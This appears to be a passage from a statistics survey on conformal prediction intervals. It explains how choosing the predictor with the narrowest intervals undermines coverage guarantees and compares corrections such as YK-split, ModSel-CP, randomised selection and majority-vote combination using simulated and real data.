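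They also suggest dividing each interval's width by the width of an interval that ignores the covariates. For the school tests this baseline is 3.24, and even the best methods' intervals were only about 7% narrower. For the power plant it is 3.49, and the forest's intervals were less than a fifth as wide.

Holding back cases for calibration widened the intervals. On 372 property sales, the Gaussian process's uncalibrated intervals had an average width of 0.54 and 92.8% coverage. Its calibrated intervals, from a model fitted to half as many cases, had an average width of 0.68 and 89.9% coverage. Using 75% of the cases for fitting instead of 50% narrowed the calibrated intervals by 7% on average and hardly changed coverage.

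Among the calibrated methods, the random forest had the narrowest intervals on five of the ten data sets, although it ran with default settings and constant-width intervals. Its advantage over the networks is hard to interpret because the networks had a single hidden layer of 64 units on every data set and might have done better with more tuning. The study reports means and standard deviations for each method separately, so readers cannot tell how often one method beat another on the same split, or how far missed outcomes lay outside their intervals.

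### One common score or each predictor's best

The study uses plain residuals for two methods and lets the interval width vary for the others, which raises the question of whether every predictor should use the same nonconformity score. With a common score such as the plain residual, any difference in width comes from the sizes of the predictors' errors. A common score is also simple and leaves the analyst few choices. On the crime data, the neural network and the forest had nearly the same accuracy and interval width. The deep ensemble was hardly more accurate, but its intervals were 18% narrower, so most of that reduction must come from letting the width vary.

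The objection is that using the same score for every predictor can ignore what a predictor does well. A Gaussian process estimates its own uncertainty for each case, and in Papadopoulos's simulation with a correct model, ignoring this estimate nearly doubled the width of the intervals. Someone who wanted narrow intervals would not use the model that way. On the Facebook data, the forest explained more of the variance than the quantile regression network, but the network's intervals were 24% narrower, which a comparison using only plain residuals would not have shown.

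Letting each predictor use its best score comes closer to what users will get, but it can make the comparison unfair. A predictor with five scores to choose from has more chances to win by luck than a predictor with one. A predictor can also get credit that belongs to a separate model of its errors. With split conformal prediction, an analyst can divide a neural network's residuals by a difficulty estimate from a random forest, so a good difficulty estimate is not necessarily a merit of the predictor it is paired with.

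The better design is to run every predictor with plain residuals and with the same short list of other scores, chosen in advance, and to judge the resulting intervals by the interval score on the same test cases. If the ranking stays the same, the predictors' errors are enough to explain it. If it changes, as it probably would on the Facebook data, an analyst who needs intervals should choose the best combination of predictor and score, and should not credit the result to the predictor alone.

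## Choosing the predictor with the narrowest intervals

If an analyst calibrates several predictors and keeps the one with the narrowest intervals, the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Each predictor's intervals are valid on their own, but the narrowest tend to come from a predictor whose calibration residuals happened to be small. Yang and Kuchibhotla (2021) call this "a form of cherry-picking" in *Finite-sample Efficient Conformal Prediction*. The loss of coverage depends on the number of predictors and calibration cases, and several methods can prevent it.

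### Why the winning intervals are too narrow

Suppose an analyst has 100 predictors that are equally accurate and make unrelated errors. With 400 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, each predictor's interval half-width is its 361st smallest absolute residual. The half-widths differ only by chance, so the narrowest intervals belong to a predictor whose calibration residuals happened to be small. Its errors on new cases are as large as the others', so its realised coverage averages about 86%. If the errors are normal, its intervals are about 10% too narrow.

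The ranking argument fails because the selection uses the calibration residuals but not the new residual. The naive recipe described at the start has the same flaw, but choosing among 100 fixed predictors leaves less room for overfitting than fitting a predictor freely.

Luck matters less if one predictor is clearly the most accurate, because it then has the narrowest intervals with almost any calibration set. It also matters less if the predictors make similar errors on the same cases, since their half-widths then rise and fall together.

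### A lower bound on coverage

Yang and Kuchibhotla proved a lower bound on the coverage of the narrowest of K split conformal intervals. In the form given by Liang, Zhu and Barber (2026), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, it is

1 − α − (√(½ log(2K)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n)/√n,

where n is the number of calibration cases. The cases must be independent draws from one distribution. For 100 predictors, 400 calibration cases and a 90% target, the expression in brackets is 1.92. Dividing it by √400 = 20 gives a loss of 9.6 percentage points, so the guaranteed coverage is only about 80%.

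The proof compares the selected interval's coverage of the calibration outcomes, which is slightly above 90% by construction, with its probability of covering a new outcome. For one predictor, the gap between the two is of order 1/√n at every possible half-width at once. The largest gap among K predictors grows only with the square root of log K, so going from 100 to 10,000 predictors lowers the guarantee by 3 points, to 77%. Adding up the K chances of a miss would instead give a guarantee of 1 − Kα, which is already zero for ten predictors.

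The 80% is a worst-case floor, and actual coverage is usually higher. For a single predictor, where there is no selection, the formula gives 85.6% instead of 90%. In the example with unrelated errors, coverage was 86%. The loss is small when there are few predictors to choose from or the calibration set is large. With 100 predictors and 10,000 calibration cases, the floor is 88%.

Yang and Kuchibhotla also prove a lower bound on realised coverage. With 100 predictors and 400 cases, realised coverage is at least 80% in at least 95% of data sets. They note that their proof also applies when an analyst splits the data many times and reports the narrowest result.

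### Choices made before calibration

An analyst who chooses a predictor without using the calibration outcomes doesn't need to correct for the choice. The analyst can therefore compare and tune predictors on the training set, and can even build trial intervals there and choose the predictor with the narrowest ones.

Choosing a predictor by its squared error or interval score on the calibration cases can also reduce coverage, even if the analyst never looks at the widths, because small errors on those cases can be due to luck. Trying several nonconformity scores after calibration has the same effect as trying several predictors. Ten predictors with five scores each make 50 candidates, so K in the bound should be 50.

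### A second split or a stricter level

The simplest remedy uses separate cases for selection and calibration. Liang and colleagues call it YK-split, after Yang and Kuchibhotla.

1. Fit all the predictors to the training set.
2. Divide the calibration set into two parts.
3. Use the first part to compute a half-width for each predictor, and select the predictor with the narrowest intervals.
4. Discard the half-width from step 3 and compute a new one for the selected predictor from the second part.

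The second part was not used to select the predictor, so coverage is at least 1 − α for exchangeable data. Comparing the predictors at matched coverage on a separate test set can replace step 3, because this comparison sets the half-widths without using the calibration cases. Step 4 can then use the whole calibration set.

Splitting the data leaves fewer cases for each step, so the selection is less reliable and the final half-width varies more. Yang and Kuchibhotla proved that, under smoothness conditions on the residuals, the excess width over the narrowest candidate shrinks roughly in proportion to √(log K) divided by the square root of the smaller part's size. *Finite-Sample Optimal Conformal Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses the same remedy when the covariate distribution changes, selecting a score by its estimated interval length on the new population and then calibrating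 on fresh data.

YK-adjust avoids the second split by raising the nominal level until the lower bound on coverage reaches 90%. With 100 predictors and 400 cases, the level must be 99.6%, which makes the half-width equal to the largest of the 400 residuals. With normal errors, the intervals are then nearly twice as wide as ordinary 90% intervals. With 100 cases, they are infinite even for two predictors. The method always makes the intervals wide enough for the worst case, although that case rarely occurs.

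### Repeating the selection for each trial outcome

Liang and colleagues' method, ModSel-CP, uses all the calibration cases both to select the predictor and to calibrate its intervals. Following the idea of full conformal prediction, it includes the new case in the selection, with a trial outcome y.

1. Compute the scores of all n + 1 cases under every predictor.
2. For each predictor, take the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as its threshold.
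3. Select the predictor whose threshold gives the narrowest intervals on average.
4. Keep y if the new case's score under this predictor is at most the threshold.
5. Repeat for the next trial outcome.

When y is the true outcome, the selection treats all n + 1 cases alike, so the ranking argument applies again and coverage is at least 1 − α. The predictors are trained on separate data, so the method never refits them.

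With absolute residuals, the analyst does not need to try every outcome. Adding one case either leaves a predictor's threshold at its k-th smallest old residual or lowers it, but never below the (k − 1)-th smallest. Let q be the smallest half-width among the predictors, based on the old cases alone. A predictor can be selected for some trial outcome only if its (k − 1)-th smallest old residual is at most q. The final set is the union of the intervals f(x) ± q for all such predictors f.

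Suppose predictor A values a house at $284,000 and has a half-width of $30,000, the 90th smallest of 99 residuals. Predictor B values it at $290,000, and its 89th and 90th smallest residuals are $29,500 and $31,000, so A has the narrower interval on the old cases. Adding a trial price of $318,000 leaves A's threshold at $30,000 but lowers B's to $29,500, because the trial price is only $28,000 from B's prediction. The method therefore selects B and keeps $318,000. The final set runs from $254,000 to $320,000, compared with $254,000 to $314,000 for A alone. If B's 89th smallest residual had been $30,500, the method could not have selected B, and the final set would have been A's interval.

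The correction therefore widens the prediction set only a little if the leading predictors give similar predictions or if one is clearly ahead, but widens it more if two predictors nearly tie and disagree. Liang and colleagues tested this with one predictor that was always 5 too high and another that was always 5 too low, apart from normal noise of variance 1. With 200 calibration cases, the ModSel-CP sets had an average width of 13.7, against 12.6 for YK-split. ModSel-CP could rule out one predictor in most data sets, but in the others its set included two intervals whose centres were 10 apart.

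A leave-one-out variant handles such ties better. For each trial outcome, it computes each old case's residual with the predictor that would be selected without that case, and the new case's residual with the predictor selected from the old cases alone. It keeps the outcome if the new residual is at most the k-th smallest old residual. The coverage guarantee is the same, and the average width in the example was 12.6. But the set is more complicated to compute, and Liang and colleagues generally recommend ModSel-CP for its simplicity.

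### How much the corrections cost

To compare the methods, Liang and colleagues simulated linear data with 300 covariates, 15 of which affected the outcome. Each candidate predictor was a ridge regression on 30 randomly chosen covariates, fitted to 300 training cases. The table shows average interval widths relative to those of the best single predictor, with coverage in brackets. An analyst could identify that predictor only in hindsight. Nominal coverage was 90%, and each row averages 5,000 repetitions.

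| Predictors | Calibration cases | No correction | YK-split | ModSel-CP | Leave-one-out variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 0.99 (89.9%) | 1.04 (90.4%) | 1.02 (90.7%) | 1.02 (90.9%) |
| 100 | 100 | 0.92 (84.9%) | 1.09 (90.9%) | 1.07 (90.2%) | 1.05 (90.2%) |
| 1,600 | 100 | 0.91 (83.7%) | 1.14 (90.8%) | 1.10 (90.9%) | 1.10 (90.8%) |
| 200 | 50 | 0.85 (81.1%) | 1.19 (92.0%) | 1.07 (89.9%) | 1.07 (89.8%) |
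| 200 | 600 | 1.00 (89.8%) | 1.02 (89.9%) | 1.01 (90.1%) | 1.01 (90.0%) |

Without correction, coverage falls slowly as the number of predictors grows and stays far above the theoretical floor, which is 67% for 1,600 predictors and 100 cases. With 600 cases, the bias almost vanishes, and all three corrections widen the intervals by 2% or less. YK-adjust gave infinite intervals in every row except the last, where its intervals were 45% wider than those of the best single predictor.

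ModSel-CP's advantage over YK-split is clearest with 50 calibration cases. Part of it comes from rounding, which widens YK-split's intervals when only 25 cases remain for the final calibration. The gap was even larger when the covariates had heavy tails. YK-split's intervals were then 32% wider than those of the best single predictor, while ModSel-CP's were 3% narrower.

Liang and colleagues also used protein structure data with nine covariates. They trained quantile regression forests on 300 cases and varied the forest settings and quantile levels to get 400 candidates for conformalised quantile regression. They then drew 500 calibration and 100 test cases, and repeated the draw 100 times.

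| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.1% | 13.56 |
| YK-adjust | 99.2% | 19.76 |
| YK-split | 90.2% | 14.44 |
| ModSel-CP | 89.9% | 14.18 |
| Leave-one-out variant | 89.9% | 14.14 |

The best single candidate's intervals had an average width of 14.01. Uncorrected selection lost only about 2 percentage points of coverage, although the bound allows a loss of 9.5. The 400 candidates are variants of one kind of forest fitted to the same 300 cases, so they probably had similar errors. ModSel-CP's intervals were 2% narrower than YK-split's, a small gain for an analyst who finds a second split easier to explain. All repetitions used the same trained forests, so the results do not show how much the ranking would change with new training data.

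### Randomising the choice for each case

Plain residuals give intervals of constant width, so the same predictor has the narrowest interval for every new case. When widths vary, an analyst may want to pick the narrowest interval separately for each case, which can reduce coverage much more than choosing one predictor for all cases. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which one of K methods, chosen at random for each case, returns an empty set and the others return the whole number line. With ten methods, each covers 90% of outcomes, but the smallest set is always empty, so it never contains the outcome.

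Their remedy is to make the choice partly random, so that it depends less on the widths. Before seeing the intervals, the analyst gives each predictor a probability, for instance 1/K. After seeing them, the analyst may multiply each probability by at most e^η, for an η fixed in advance. The MinSE rule gives the narrowest interval as much probability as this limit allows, then the next narrowest, until the probabilities add up to 1. It then draws one interval using these probabilities.

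Drawing with the original probabilities would miss the outcome with probability at most α, because that draw ignores the intervals. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of e^η, the selected interval has coverage of at least

1 − αe^η.

With ten predictors and e^η = 2, the rule picks at random among the five narrowest intervals, and each predictor needs a nominal level of 95% to guarantee 90% coverage after selection. With e^η = 10, the rule always picks the narrowest interval, but each predictor needs a level of 99%. The full version also lets the analyst add a total of τ to the selection probabilities, which lowers the guaranteed coverage by τ. An adaptive version, AdaMinSE, sets η and τ for each case.

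The gain depends on how much the predictors' relative accuracy varies from case to case. Hegazy and colleagues simulated y = |x| plus noise and used the predictors x and −x, each of which is right on one side of zero. They raised the level from 95% to 97.5% and picked the narrower interval in each case. The 95% intervals from either predictor alone were about 30% wider on average.

A version without the random draw keeps a value if the intervals containing it have a total probability of at least one half, but this doubles the bound on the probability of a miss.

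For split conformal prediction, Hegazy and colleagues also offer a recalibrated version that avoids the stricter levels. It uses an auxiliary part of the data to set a rule for selecting a predictor at each covariate value. The analyst then applies this rule to every calibration case and finds the rank of the case's score under the predictor selected for it. The k-th smallest rank, with k as in split conformal prediction, determines which calibration score is the threshold for a new case. Using ranks makes predictors comparable even when their scores are on different scales.

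The stated guarantee of 1 − α for this version is slightly too strong, because the proof doesn't cover ties between ranks from different predictors. With continuous scores, K predictors and m calibration cases, ties can lower coverage by at most (K − 1)/(m + 1), which is about 2.5 percentage points for six predictors and 200 cases.

In tests on abalone, house price and bicycle hire data, the recalibrated version had the narrowest intervals on average. MinSE and AdaMinSE covered more than the intended 90%, and on the bicycle data they gave wider intervals than the other methods. Hegazy and colleagues divided the covariate space into five clusters and trained each predictor on only some of the data, which favoured selecting a predictor for each case. Without the clusters, one predictor tended to be best everywhere. MinSE and AdaMinSE then gave wider intervals than methods that select one predictor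 for all cases, while the recalibrated version remained competitive.

### Different predictors in different regions

*Localized conformal model selection* (Wang and Wang, 2026) also lets the selected predictor vary, but without a random draw. For a given case, the method weights the calibration residuals by how close their covariates are to that case, uses the weighted residuals to compute a half-width for each predictor, and selects the predictor with the narrowest interval. It can therefore select a predictor that follows rapid changes in regions where the curve oscillates, and a smoother one elsewhere.

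To restore symmetry, they apply the same selection to every calibration case, using all the other cases, including the new one. The new outcome is unknown, so they compute each predictor's shortest and longest possible intervals by setting the new residual to zero and then to infinity. For each calibration case, they list the predictors whose shortest possible interval is no longer than the smallest of the predictors' longest possible intervals. This list always contains the predictor that would be selected if the new outcome were known. From these lists they find a range of local levels that must include the right one, and the final set is the union of the narrowest local intervals over this range.

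The method guarantees marginal coverage of at least 1 − α, but not conditional coverage. It also needs far more computation than split conformal prediction, because it repeats the selection for every calibration case and every local level.

Wang and Wang tested the method at the 90% level on two simulated curves with one covariate. The table compares average interval lengths with those of the best single predictor in hindsight, for 1,000 cases and a local bandwidth of 0.3.

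| Curve | Noise standard deviation | Localised selection | Best single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sine waves joined at zero | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Two sine waves joined at zero | 0.3 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| sin(x³) | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| sin(x³) | 0.3 | 1.42 | 1.55 |

For the sine waves with more noise, the intervals ranged from 2% shorter to 5% longer, depending on the sample size and bandwidth. They could not have been much shorter, because even intervals around the true curve would have a length of 0.99. Wang and Wang describe the reduction for sin(x³) as roughly 25% to 35%, but this applies only to the low-noise data, and the reduction was 8% to 9% with more noise. They say that coverage stayed at the nominal level but give no coverage figures.

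### Combining predictors

Combining several predictors can be more accurate than selecting the best one for all cases. In the earlier example with Y = X₁ + X₂, where each predictor uses one of the two variables, averaging the predictions gives an error of Y/2 and reduces the half-width from 1.645 to 1.163.

An analyst who fixes the weight of each predictor before calibration can treat the combination as a single predictor and keep the full coverage guarantee of 1 − α. Tuning the weights on the calibration cases brings back the selection bias.

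Analysts can also combine finished intervals, for instance by majority vote, which keeps the values that lie in more than half of them. If three intervals run from $254,000 to $314,000, $260,000 to $320,000 and $280,000 to $350,000, the vote gives $260,000 to $320,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the result covers the outcome with probability at least 1 − 2α. The vote excludes the outcome only if at least half of the intervals miss it. The expected share of intervals that miss is at most α, so the probability that at least half miss is at most 2α.

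This guarantee holds no matter how the intervals depend on one another. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (2024) improves on the simple vote when the intervals are exchangeable, as they are when they come from repeated random splits of the same data. Wong, Prinster and colleagues, in *Improving Coverage in Combined Prediction Sets with Weighted p-values*, propose weighting the sets to improve worst-case coverage. *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation* (2025) gives each score its own allowed error rate and keeps only the values that lie in every set. If the error rates are fixed in advance and add up to α, coverage is at least 1 − α.

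*Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) points out that combining finished intervals discards information that combining predictions or scores retains. In the case with X₁ = 2 and X₂ = −2, the two 90% intervals do not overlap, so a vote between them gives an empty set. The average of the two predictions is 0, and its interval, from −1.163 to 1.163, contains the true outcome of 0.

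If there are too few cases to set any aside, the analyst can compute the weights inside full conformal prediction. *CBMA* (2025) does this with Bayesian model averaging, which weights each model by how well it explains the data and by its prior probability. The method uses the same data for the fits, the scores and the weights, but coverage still holds if the new case, with its trial outcome, is treated exactly like the old cases in all three.
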